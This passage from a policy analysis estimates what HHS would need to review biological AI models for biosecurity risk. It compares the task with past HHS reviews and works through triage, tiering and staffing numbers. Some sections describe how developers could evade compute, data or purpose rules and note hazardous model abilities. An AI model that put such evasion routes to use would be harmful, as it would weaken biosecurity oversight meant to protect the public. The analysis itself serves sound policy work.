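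The July policy may also take more expert time per case than the rules it replaced. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a change from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach that considers the potential consequences of the research. An official can check a list in minutes, but judging consequences takes someone who understands the experiment, and HHS would also want these experts for model review.

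NIH has fewer people for this work than it had two years ago. In February 2025 it fired about 1,200 probationary employees, including some in its occupational health and safety division, according to NOTUS. A judge found the firings illegal, but it was unclear whether that division had rehired anyone. Bloomberg Law's *NIH Gets Institute, Center Acting Directors After Mass Layoffs* (2025) reported that a second round on April 1 targeted another 1,200. Kozlov's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* (2026) reported that by February 2026 almost 20% of NIH's 2024 workforce of 21,000, or roughly 4,000 people, had left or lost their jobs.

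The staff losses reached NIAID, the institute that made all four P3CO referrals. In 2026 the administration forced out Kelly Poe, who ran the division that manages NIAID's grants and grant policies, and her deputy, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*. NIH offered both of them posts at an institute that works on minority health. If HHS asked NIAID to pick out the models that need review, as it once picked out experiments, it would be relying on an office that had just lost its two most senior managers.

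The HHS workforce fell from more than 92,000 in 2024 to just over 76,000 at the start of 2026, according to federal personnel data that the Partnership to End Addiction summarized. A year after the layoffs, Healthcare Dive reported complaints about a marked loss of institutional knowledge. HHS keeps the reasoning behind its P3CO decisions confidential, so when the officials who took part in those decisions leave, their successors have little public record to learn from.

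HHS can still hire, and Pink Sheet's *After Layoffs, HHS Plans 12,000 New Hires Aligned With Trump Administration Priorities* suggests that it intends to. Even 140 model reviewers would be only about 1% of those planned hires. According to GAO's *HHS Emergency Agency Needs to Strengthen Workforce Planning* (2024), ASPR's workforce roughly doubled from 1,000 to almost 2,000 between 2019 and 2022, mostly because it brought in contract staff for the COVID-19 response. Contractors could install models and run standard tests, but they would be a weaker choice for deciding whether a university may publish its work, because a contractor's staff can change with every contract.

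Security checks would slow the hiring. Test results that show which models are most useful for altering a virus could help someone alter one, so reviewers might need clearances. ASPR processed more than 300 requests for background investigations in 2025, and 140 new reviewers would increase that number by almost half.

People who understand both viruses and machine learning would be the scarcest. The Framework's ten disciplines do not include machine learning, although it allows for "other relevant areas". GAO's standard for good oversight requires enough staff with the expertise to make sound safety and security assessments. GAO's auditors could not tell whether the P3CO group met that standard even for pathogens, because HHS does not publish the members' qualifications. Outsiders likewise cannot tell whether the group includes anyone who could test a model.

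HHS could pair a virologist, who knows which mutations would matter, with an engineer, who knows whether a model scored well because of real ability or only because its training data included the test data, rather than look for both skills in one person. In the longer review, testing and checking safeguards take 120 of the 200 hours. If engineers did all of that work, a team of 140 would need about 84 engineers and 56 biologists, lawyers and other specialists. In the shorter review, the team of 28 would need about 10 engineers.

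A federal agency could realistically recruit ten staff. Recruiting 84 would be much harder, because HHS would be competing with AI companies that generally pay experienced engineers far more than ASPR's average salary. HHS could also ask outside scientists to review models part-time, as NIH does for grant applications. But university laboratories build most of the models, so many of the best-qualified reviewers would be judging the work of competitors or colleagues.

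## How have other HHS reviews coped with rising volume?

Three other HHS reviews have faced far more cases than one expert committee could study closely. NIH's gene therapy committee limited its reviews to the most novel cases and later stopped reviewing them. FDA authorizes nearly all AI medical devices by comparing them with devices already on the market. For laboratory work with altered genes, NIH writes the rules, and committees at universities and hospitals decide most cases. All three require applicants to get permission before they act, but a university group can post a new AI model online the day it finishes training.

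### NIH's gene therapy committee

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared this would create new pathogens. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 to advise on the risks. The committee drafted the NIH Guidelines, safety rules that NIH first published in 1976, and later took on gene therapy, in which doctors put genetic material into patients to treat disease.

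According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), an NIH-commissioned study, a subcommittee drafted guidance with more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for applicants in 1985, before the committee had received its first trial proposal. The committee approved its first protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, in 1988, and at first it reviewed every protocol.

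In the early 1990s the number of gene therapy protocols rose quickly, and many of them were alike. The review process came under strain, partly because each trial also had to satisfy FDA, a local ethics board and a local biosafety committee. NIH introduced a faster procedure in 1993. In 1995 it agreed with FDA that the committee would discuss only novel protocols in public, while FDA took the main responsibility for reviewing gene therapy trials. In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee, but after the public objected, it kept the committee as an advisory body without the power to approve trials.

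From then on, the committee sorted protocols before discussing them. NIH staff sent a summary of each one to the members, who numbered up to 21 and included scientists, ethicists and lawyers. Each member recommended for or against a public discussion, and the applicant learned the outcome within 15 days. In practice, it took five votes to select a protocol. The committee then sent the applicant written questions and heard a presentation of 15 to 20 minutes at one of its quarterly meetings.

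The share of protocols that went to public review fell from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. A news article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society put the total at 50 to 100 protocols a year, so a 20% share would be 10 to 20 public reviews a year, or three to five per meeting. Discussing every protocol would have meant 13 to 25 per meeting. The Institute's history does not give the size or budget of the NIH office that did the staff work, so the cost per case is unclear.

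Follow-up on active trials also took time. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had changed the protocol without approval and that the university's ethics board had too few resources. Many scientists had also been reporting harm to patients to FDA but not to NIH. The two agencies later built a shared database, and some of the committee's members formed a safety board that met quarterly. The board reviewed all serious harm that might have come from a trial. It also reviewed summaries of more than 400 amendments and annual reports on active trials, several times the number of new protocols in a year.

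In 2013 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether gene therapy still needed a committee of its own. The Institute of Medicine found that many of the early fears, such as accidentally creating pathogens that spread, had not come true. It advised NIH to keep registering every protocol but to reserve individual reviews for those that other bodies could not judge adequately and that met at least one of three criteria:

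- The trial used a new way of delivering genes, or new genetic material, for the first time in people.
- Its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model of unproven value.
- The treatment might be toxic in ways that were not widely known, which would make it hard for other reviewers to assess.

The Institute also wanted the NIH director to be free to add cases that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

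NIH (2016) adopted this advice. Over the next two years or so, it found that only 3 of 275 protocols warranted the committee's review. That is roughly 120 protocols and one or two reviews a year. Both counts are available only for this period.

| Period | Protocols a year | Share reviewed in public | Public reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | – | 100% | All |
| 2002 | – | 37% | – |
| 2012 | 50 to 100 | 20% | 10 to 20 |
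| 2016 to 2018 | About 120 | 1% | 1 or 2 |
| Since April 2019 | NIH no longer registers them | 0% | 0 |

The drop from 20% to 1% had two possible causes, because NIH narrowed the criteria and changed who applied them at the same time. Finch and Gostin (2026) explain in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* that the 2016 rules let local ethics and biosafety boards decide whether a protocol met the criteria. Gostin chaired the Institute's study, so he is not a neutral observer. A local board that misjudged a protocol could have kept it from the national experts, much as NIAID's screening could keep an experiment from HHS. The committee still reviewed at least one landmark case in public, the first early-stage trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, in June 2016.

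NIH then cited the low number of reviews as a reason to end them. In its proposal to do so, *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), NIH noted that gene therapy researchers had to send the same protocols, annual reports and notices of serious harm to both NIH and FDA, which no other field of clinical research required. It added that FDA had issued new guidance on gene therapy and that a public database now listed clinical trials. Mezher (2018) reported in *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* that the heads of the two agencies saw no compelling need for the extra review. FDA had approved the first three gene therapies in 2017.

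*The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, an editorial in the biotechnology magazine GEN, argued more bluntly that a public review with no power to approve anything was confusing and caused needless delays. NIH (2019) made the change final that April. It stopped registering protocols and collecting annual reports on them, so it also stopped keeping its own record of the field.

NIH replaced the committee with a panel that advised on new biotechnologies but did not review individual trials. The panel last met in September 2025. Finch and Gostin believe it had too little money to keep up with the number and complexity of new technologies. Over five decades, NIH made cuts to review that made sense for individual trials but also left it without a standing public forum for the harder questions.

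### FDA's AI medical devices

FDA's caseload has grown much faster. Its list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. FDA authorized 6 such devices in 2015, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. The list shows 181 for 2026 so far, and IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, notes that the latest decision dates from June 29. At that pace, FDA is on course to authorize about 360 this year.

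Other counts for 2025 range from 295 to 331. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, cautions that the list is incomplete and that FDA sometimes adds older devices to it. The increase is too large for these differences to matter. However, the list includes only authorizations, not applications that FDA refused or companies withdrew. It measures FDA's throughput but doesn't show how many applications are waiting.

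FDA reached this volume mainly by relying on precedent. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 (96%) went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For example, a company with software that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans can show that it is as safe and effective as an earlier product that does the same thing. FDA's reviewers can then concentrate on the differences, and the company usually needs no new clinical trial. Once cleared, the software can serve as the comparison for the next product.

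Novel devices of low to moderate risk take a separate route, which 40 have used. Only 21 have taken the strictest route, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. Of the 163 devices added to the list in the past year, six took one of these two harder routes.

Precedent works especially well for AI devices because they are so alike. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, and many do a similar job, such as spotting an abnormality in a particular kind of scan. A company can also use a competitor's device as its comparison, which helps newcomers because most makers have few devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study of 1,430 devices from 740 makers, an average of about two each.

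Relying on precedent can let a product inherit an earlier product's thin evidence. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites an audit of 691 cleared devices in which 1.6% reported a randomized trial and 5.8% were later recalled. These figures suggest that FDA learns about some problems only after a device is in use, but they don't prove that its reviews were poor. The 510(k) route does not usually require trials, and a recall can be for a minor fault that a software update fixes.

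Precedent is also little help with a new kind of product. Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. According to MedTech Dive, such general-purpose models challenge regulators because developers can use them for so many tasks.

#### Fees, deadlines and planned updates

FDA has charged device makers user fees since 2002, and the money helps pay for reviewers. In return, FDA agrees to performance goals, such as deciding most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. If applications double, an agency with a fixed budget has half as much time for each one, but an agency that charges a fee for every application collects twice as much in fees. It can use that money to hire more people, although it still has to find and train them.

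Companies accept FDA's device review fees because they expect to earn money from the devices. Such fees may put pressure on an agency to please the industry that pays its staff. FDA's fees also come with goals for speed, which applicants can easily measure, while the quality of a decision may not become clear for years.

FDA has also reduced the number of repeat applications. Developers often retrain AI software, and a significant change to a device would normally need a new application. Under guidance that FDA completed in August 2025, a company can submit a plan along with the device that sets out future changes and how it will test them. If FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For instance, a company might get permission in advance to retrain its software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that accuracy stays above a set level.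 IntuitionLabs describes the guidance as a shift toward overseeing a device throughout its life.

FDA lets accredited outside organizations review applications for some of the simplest products, then makes the final decision itself. In one update of FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices, 11 products that store and process medical images were in a category eligible for this third-party review, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

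### Local biosafety committees

Most experiments with altered genes never reach a federal reviewer. The NIH Guidelines require every institution that receives NIH money for such work to have an institutional biosafety committee, which checks the risks and the laboratory's precautions. Each committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the interests of the surrounding community.

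NIH divides experiments into six classes, and only two require a decision from NIH itself. The table shows the rules in effect since the 2019 changes.

| Class of experiment | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug-resistance trait it does not naturally acquire, if this could make a disease harder to control | The committee and the NIH director approve it first |
| Other experiments on a short list of high concern | The committee and NIH staff approve it first |
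| Transferring genes into people | The committee approves it first |
| Many experiments with pathogens, animals or plants | The committee approves it first |
| Lower-risk experiments | The scientist notifies the committee when work starts |
| Exempt experiments | Nothing under the Guidelines |

For the top class, NIH also publishes the proposal and takes public comments for 15 days. It keeps a list of approved experiments, which gives later applicants a precedent. When a local committee is unsure whether an experiment belongs in the top class, it can ask NIH to decide.

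The institutions supply the reviewers, so NIH does not need to hire more staff when the number of experiments grows. Because each committee keeps its own schedule, there is no single review time to compare with FDA's. The network can also expand. The number of ethics boards, which are similar local committees that protect people in medical research, rose from 491 in 1995 to about 4,000 in 2008, according to the Institute of Medicine.

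If an institution receives NIH funds for any recombinant DNA research, all of its recombinant DNA research must follow the Guidelines, including privately funded projects. The Institute also reported that private organizations often complied voluntarily. NIH extended the Guidelines beyond the projects it funds without a new law. In the 1970s and early 1980s, members of Congress proposed turning the Guidelines into regulations and applying them to all private research, but no such bill passed.

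Delegation spreads work but can also add to it, because each hospital in a vaccine trial may have its own committee review the same vaccine. *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review* (Enama, Jones and colleagues, 2012) reports that HIV vaccines from a single NIH research center went through more than 100 local reviews in ten years. Most of those reviews probably added little to what the first few had established. The rules had also fallen behind the evidence, since in 2012 NIH still required local review of another vaccine, based on a canarypox virus, after more than 20 years of use in people and wide use of similar vaccines in animals.

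Much less is known about the quality of the decisions. The best evidence on consistency concerns ethics boards. The Institute of Medicine cited a 2011 review which found that boards given identical protocols did not always make consistent recommendations or follow federal policy. It also cited a 2002 assessment that boards saw gene therapy so rarely that they had to relearn the subject periodically. Biosafety committees are also small, local and dependent on the expertise at hand, so they may well have the same problems, but this is an inference. Finch and Gostin add that both kinds of board have limited capacity to address ethical questions.

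Members of a local committee may also be judging their colleagues' work. NIH's gene therapy committee was stricter and barred members with ties to an institution in a trial from discussing the trial or voting on it. A biosafety committee could not adopt that rule, because most of its members usually work at the institution whose research it reviews.

Outsiders now have a better chance of checking the committees' decisions. According to GAO, institutions with NIH funding for this research must post the minutes of every committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, as soon as the committee approves them. Previously, they had to provide minutes only on request. NIH has also begun publishing the committees' membership lists. Because minutes are supposed to record the reasons for a decision, including the risk assessment, a researcher could now compare how 50 committees handled the same type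 of experiment. HHS has disclosed much less about the four P3CO decisions.

### What made the larger caseloads possible

These reviews used five features to handle more cases, and each depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

| Feature | Where HHS used it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | NIH exempted certain gene-based vaccines for infectious diseases from the gene therapy committee's review | Enough experience to know which cases are safe |
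| Precedent | FDA compares new devices with older ones | A similar product with the same purpose |
| Delegation | Local committees decide most gene experiments, and FDA took over gene therapy trials | Another competent reviewer who will see the case |
| Fees | Device makers pay toward FDA's reviewers | Applicants who expect to earn money |
| Deadlines | FDA has 30 days to put a proposed gene therapy trial on hold | Enough staff to make a sound decision in time |

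Exemption, precedent and delegation reduce the work that federal experts have to do, and fees pay for more of that work. Deadlines limit how long a case can wait and force an agency to decide which cases matter most, but they neither reduce the work nor fund it. With too few reviewers, a deadline could lead to hasty approvals.

After the sorting began, the gene therapy committee's central experts gave a close public review to at most 20 or so protocols a year. In the past year, FDA put only six AI devices through its harder routes, and the other 157 still received a real but narrower examination. Hundreds of cases a year were manageable because few of them received the deepest review.

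### Where the likeness to AI models fails

Doctors had to register an NIH-covered gene therapy trial before enrolling a patient, and a company must get FDA's authorization before selling a medical device that needs it. These rules bring cases to the reviewer. Developers of biological models face no such rule, so HHS would often learn of a model only after its release.

Scientists can evade even a required review. In 1980 an American scientist carried out the first gene transfer experiment in patients in Italy and Israel to avoid NIH's committee. NIH later barred him from funding. The penalty was effective because he wanted grants and because an experiment on patients is hard to hide. NIH's funding gives it similar influence over a university laboratory that trains a model, but not over a company with private capital or a student working abroad.

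Regulators can stop a trial or recall a device when something goes wrong. Published model weights cannot be recalled, so reviewers of models could rely less on lessons from early users. FDA's advance approval of updates works because the manufacturer controls the product and has promised to change it only in certain ways. Anyone can fine-tune an open model without agreeing to such limits.

Gene therapy also produced evidence that justified lighter review. Doctors knew who had received a treatment, followed those patients and reported harm, and after decades of such data the Institute of Medicine could conclude that many early fears were unfounded. Misuse of a biological model, however, would probably be rare and secret, and investigators might never learn which software the attacker had used. Ten years without a known attack would therefore be weaker evidence that a type of model is safe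 than ten years of healthy patients would be that a treatment is safe.

NIH could stop reviewing gene therapy trials because FDA was already examining them. No other agency examines biological AI models that way, so if HHS exempted a model by mistake, probably nobody else in government would catch the error before release.

Precedent may carry over better than the other features, since a reviewer could approve a new model that is no better than an open one at the same job. But comparing models would be harder than comparing medical devices, because a model has many uses. Two models might be equally good at designing enzymes but differ greatly at predicting how a virus could escape antibodies, so reviewers would need to know which abilities to compare.

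## How could triage or tiering cut the load, and what would it miss?

Triage is a quick first sort that decides which cases get a closer look. With it, HHS could review 840 models a year using five or six full-time reviewers, instead of the 28 it would need to spend 40 hours on every model. The most worrying models would still get 200 hours each. On the assumptions in the worked example below, triage would miss about two worrying models a year. HHS's limited reach would matter more, because it probably funds only about one in five new models.

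Tiering is more formal than triage and assigns each model to a fixed class with its own depth of review. Both approaches need a rule for sorting models and someone to apply it.

### Sorting by computing power

The US government has tried one sorting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ calculations. For other models the threshold was 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. Developers had to describe their plans, their security for the weights and their tests for dangerous abilities, but they did not need permission to release a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

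Very few biological models exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* put xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, at about six times the threshold. John Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a blog post for the research group GovAI, counted two others, ESM3 and Galactica. Only ESM3 remains after excluding xTrimoPGLM-100B, which is Chinese, and Galactica, which Epoch thought probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was text.

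A lower threshold would have covered more models. Over a dozen were within a factor of ten of the actual threshold, and those that used at least 10²² operations included ProtBERT and the largest version of ESM-2. Developers fine-tune these two model families more than any others, so computing power is a reasonable way to find important base models.

A threshold based on training compute is a poor way to find dangerous models. The smallest models for which Epoch AI has estimates used about 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the threshold, and a small model of a single virus could worry a reviewer more than a huge model of all proteins. Epoch AI does not consider computing power the main constraint on biological AI, and suggests that it may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small part of its database, so HHS would often have to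 ask developers for the figure.

Developers could also get around the rule. A language model trained with 10²⁵ operations could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still have mostly text in its training data. The lower threshold covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it would not have applied, and the model would have been well under the higher one. Fine-tuning an open model is even easier, since it takes little new computing.

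### Sorting by training data

A model's training data is a better guide to what it can do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five levels of pathogen data. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 3 covers data on how transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion varies among viruses likely to infect people, and level 4 covers variants that are more dangerous than known natural strains. The proposal covers access to new data, but HHS could use the same levels to sort models by their training data.

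The evidence for this rule comes from models whose developers left data out. ESM3 was noticeably worse at virus-related tasks when trained without viral proteins, and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. However, the rule would have cleared ESM3 because its developers removed sequences of concern, and Chan and colleagues describe tests in which the model still reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts.

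How much tiering cuts the load, and what it misses, depends heavily on the level at which review starts. About 2% of the 252 million entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, come from viruses, so a rule that flagged any viral data could flag many of the 93 models in Epoch's 2026 database that trained on UniProt. Most of those models have nothing to do with disease. Starting at level 3 would avoid this, but it would let through models that learn from plain viral sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses replicate from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if such models generalize well enough. A rule about viruses would also miss models that redesign toxins.

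Developers could most easily evade a data rule by describing their data vaguely. Epoch could not identify the training data for 187 models, or about 130 a year. If HHS flagged them all, they alone would outnumber the flagged models in the worked example below. If it cleared them, developers would learn that the quickest way through review was to say nothing about their data. HHS could avoid this problem by requiring developers to name their data on a form.

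### Sorting by purpose, tests or base model

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI, lists possible misuses for eight types of tool. For example, someone could use a tool that predicts pathogens' properties to look for changes that increase virulence. A reviewer could check whether any misuse listed for a model's type is realistic. This would catch most models of pathogens but could miss general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to check.

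Sorting models by purpose also depends on how developers describe them. A developer could present the same model as a way to predict immune escape or to design better vaccines. Epoch's software categorized each model by the function its paper emphasized, so the wording of the abstract could determine the category. Halstead identifies a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which defines high-risk systems partly by their intended use. Developers generally don't intend protein models for weapons, so that criterion could miss models that might be misused.

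Sorting models by measured ability would come closest to the real concern, but the tests can be hazardous. Red-teaming a chatbot (trying to make it give unacceptable answers) usually checks whether it will reveal what experts already know. Halstead warns that red-teaming a biological tool might produce a new dangerous design, and someone might have to build the virus to find out whether the design works. Smith, Rose and colleagues also concluded that such evaluations were not yet practical for these tools, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, advice from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Both recommend regular reviews of the published literature instead.

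A literature review is safe and quick enough for triage, but it works only for models that someone has already written about, and it depends on what developers choose to measure. A team that never tests its model on viruses has no worrying results to report, so a rule based on results would give teams a reason not to test. Carter and Butchello suggest three warning signs that a reviewer could check without new tests: whether the developers trained or validated the model with new laboratory data, whether it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, and whether it works across many organisms.

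Reviewing base models instead of the models built from them would save some work. In Epoch's database, 87 of the 253 fine-tuned models come from just four bases: ESM-2, ProtBERT, AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2. If reviewers had cleared those four, they could have passed the 87, about 60 a year, with little effort. But the fine-tuned version of Evo 2 shows why a base model's clearance should cover a new version only if the added data is harmless too.

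The table applies four of these rules to five hypothetical models. It leaves out measured ability because the answer would depend on whether anyone had run the tests.

| Model | Over 10²³ operations | Data on human viruses | Pathogen-related purpose | Worrying base model | Merits a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, fine-tuned to predict which enzymes survive heat | No | No | No | No | No |
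| Very large protein model without viral data | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, because others could fine-tune it |
| Small model of how flu mutations evade antibodies | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model that designs gene therapy viruses to avoid immunity | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but briefly |
| ESM-2, fine-tuned to redesign a protein toxin | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The gene therapy model resembles an example that Carter and Butchello rate as medium risk. It designs versions of a virus that doctors commonly use to deliver genes, and what it learns is unlikely to carry over to other viruses. The toxin model passes all four rules because its developers could describe it as ordinary protein engineering. HHS would therefore do better to flag any model that meets at least one rule, and to ask directly whether the model could help someone alter a toxin or pathogen.

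### Who does the sorting

Developers know their models best and could fill in a form with almost no work for HHS. But their record on assessing risk is weak. Epoch found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of models and safeguards of any kind for 3.2% (about 38 models).

These percentages look worse than they are, because a team that predicts the heat resistance of enzymes has little reason to assess biosecurity risks. Epoch also counted only concrete actions, so a sentence about benefits outweighing risks did not qualify, and a team that consulted an expert without mentioning it in the paper would have counted as doing nothing. The distribution is more worrying, because frontier chatbots account for more than half of the models with safeguards and more than half of those with risk assessments. Most of the universities that build specialized models have neither added safeguards nor assessed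 risks.

Epoch's figures cover a period when almost nobody required an assessment, so they can't be used to predict how honestly developers would answer a mandatory form. Lack of expertise may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. According to Carter and Butchello, a good assessment draws on knowledge of how people make biological weapons and where they get stuck, and many developers have no access to that expertise. The developers they interviewed often judged the risk of their own tools ad hoc. Companies have the expertise but also an incentive to release quickly. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers their safety frameworks useful but inconsistent and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

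Self-assessment needs outside checks. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research allows audits of up to a quarter of scientists' declarations. If HHS audited a quarter of 840 models a year and spent two hours on each, it would need 420 hours, about a third of one reviewer's annual time.

Universities could do the checking instead. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' plan, the lead scientist classifies a dataset with a simple tool, and an institutional or regional committee reviews the decision. A new national board of experts would set the rules and review the most concerning cases. A regional committee would see more cases than a single university's committee and could afford a specialist. Any committee would still need clear rules, since Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing ones for asking people outside a field to interpret phrases such as "reasonably anticipated". University committees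 would also miss models from companies and independent programmers.

HHS staff would be more consistent than hundreds of committees, and triaging all 840 models at two hours each would take only 1.4 reviewers. But NIH's record with similar work is mixed. Its staff committees decide who may use certain human genetic data, and scientists have complained of waits of several months, unexplained decisions and little chance to appeal. NIH also funds much of this research. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders.

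Software could read every paper within days. Epoch's screening pipeline is the closest existing example. It had to support each detail with a quotation that a person could check, which would suit triage. But Epoch used it to find papers that introduce a biological model, which is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, and its error rate is unknown even at finding those papers.

Better evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compared language models with experts on 77 questions about 24 papers on microbes that may cause cancer. GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Nano, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Invented answers were rare, though GPT-5 Nano and another small model produced more of them. The sample is small, and agreement with experts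 shows accuracy only if the experts are right. The researchers who wrote the 24 papers also had no reason to mislead a reader, whereas a developer who wanted quick clearance could write a paper to mislead the software.

Replacing the human triage with software would save at most 1.4 reviewers. Its greater value would be in finding models that nobody had submitted.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are assumptions, apart from the estimate of 840 models a year. Suppose that 2% of the models are of concern, which is half the central estimate of 4% from the Global Risk Index. That makes 17 models of concern and 823 harmless ones. A reviewer spends two hours on each model and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is of concern.

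The reviewer flags 15 of the 17 models of concern and misses two. The reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models, or 82, so 97 go forward. Each of these gets a 20-hour check, which identifies the 15 correctly, and those 15 get a 200-hour full review:

840 × 2 = 1,680 hours of triage

97 × 20 = 1,940 hours of checks

15 × 200 = 3,000 hours of full review

1,680 + 1,940 + 3,000 = 6,620 hours a year

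6,620 ÷ 1,200 usable hours ≈ 5.5 reviewers

Even if triage is 90% accurate, only about one in six flagged models is of concern, because harmless models far outnumber harmful ones. The false alarms take little time to review. All 82 together take 1,640 hours, or the work of 1.4 reviewers.

Triage also eases the committee bottleneck. With 15 cases a year, a single committee would use about 58% of its capacity and the average decision would take about five weeks.

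The results change with the assumptions:

| Share of concern | Worrying models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Total flagged | Worrying models missed | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 97 | 2 | 6,620 | 5.5 |
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 57 | 1 | 6,020 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 179 | 3 | 8,060 | 6.7 |
| 2% | 99% | 30% | 264 | Fewer than 1 | 10,360 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 1 | 4,880 | 4.1 |
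| 4% | 90% | 10% | 112 | 3 | 10,120 | 8.4 |
| 16% | 90% | 10% | 192 | 13 | 29,720 | 24.8 |

Staffing depends more on the share of models that are of concern than on the accuracy of triage. If 4% were of concern, HHS would have 31 full reviews a year and need a second committee. At 16%, the high estimate, it would need almost 25 reviewers and five committees.

The row with 99% and 30% describes a cautious reviewer who flags anything doubtful. Compared with the first row, HHS would need about three more reviewers, and misses would fall from two a year to about one every six years. The extra reviewers are probably worthwhile, since HHS could not reverse a miss. The burden on developers would be larger, because 247 harmless models a year would have to wait for a check.

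The example optimistically assumes that the 20-hour check never fails. If it were also right only 90% of the time, HHS would miss about three models a year instead of two and would do full reviews of eight harmless ones. The total workload would rise to about 8,000 hours, or 6.6 reviewers. These figures still assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a misleading paper could cause errors in both.

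### Models that slip past a one-time review

Some models become risky only in combination. One model might propose thousands of variants of a protein and another might score how well each avoids antibodies. Neither would look alarming alone, but an AI agent could run them in a loop. Fixed categories miss risks of this kind, according to seminar slides published by the Asia Centre for Health Security (ACHS, 2026).

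Reviewers could not check every combination of models. A year's 840 models make about 352,000 pairs, and spending two hours on each would take almost 600 reviewers. Testing the agents would be more practical, because only a few companies make the most capable ones. Reviewers could give each new agent the same set of strong biological tools and see what it can do with them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), an initial assessment by RAND, recommends targeted tests of agents' ability to design. If a new agent did much better than earlier ones, HHS could reopen the cases of the tools the agent had used.

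Fine-tuning is harder to monitor because anyone can do it privately. A reviewer could judge an open model as if someone had already fine-tuned it on the most relevant public data, but this would push more base models into full review. Restricting access to the most sensitive new data would also help, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it would make open releases less worrying. Their plan doesn't restrict existing data, so it wouldn't address fine-tuning on what is already public.

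Sorting the 1,196 models already in Epoch's database would take about 2,400 hours, or two reviewers for a year. It would be worthwhile even though HHS could not withdraw those with open weights, because reviewers need to know what anyone can already do for free to judge whether a new model adds any danger. However, this baseline could drift as new models are approved. If each model is only slightly better than the last, reviewers could approve ten in a row and end up with a large increase in ability that they would have refused in a single step. They would need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as the latest baseline.

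Foreign models limit the review more than any error in triage. If 40% of the 17 models of concern are American and HHS funds half of those, only about three would fall under a review tied to HHS grants, and the other 14 would not have to apply. Extending the rule to all American developers would raise the number to about seven. It might also encourage developers to move, which Halstead considers a particular risk because these models are cheap to build and their developers already work in many countries. HHS could still read about foreign models and warn DNA suppliers or other governments, but it could not delay their release.

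### A three-tier scheme

A plausible scheme would combine the sorting rules, clear most models quickly and send only a few to the panel. The numbers below come from the worked example, and the deadlines are suggestions.

| Tier | Models a year | Review | Deadline | If HHS misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | 743 | Developer's form and two-hour triage | 7 days | Developer may release the model |
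| 2. Short check | 82 | Triage, then a 20-hour check by one or two specialists | 30 days | Developer may release the model |
| 3. Full review | 15 | Both earlier steps, then a 200-hour review by a panel | 90 days | Developer may offer the model to vetted users but not publish the weights |

Developers would submit the form before release, naming the model's training data, purpose and base model. A model would leave tier 1 if it used level 3 or 4 data, had a purpose related to pathogens or toxins, came from a base model in a higher tier, or used more than 10²³ operations. Triage would also catch forms that developers had filled in wrongly. A model would move from tier 2 to tier 3 if the check found it clearly better than free tools at a step toward harm.

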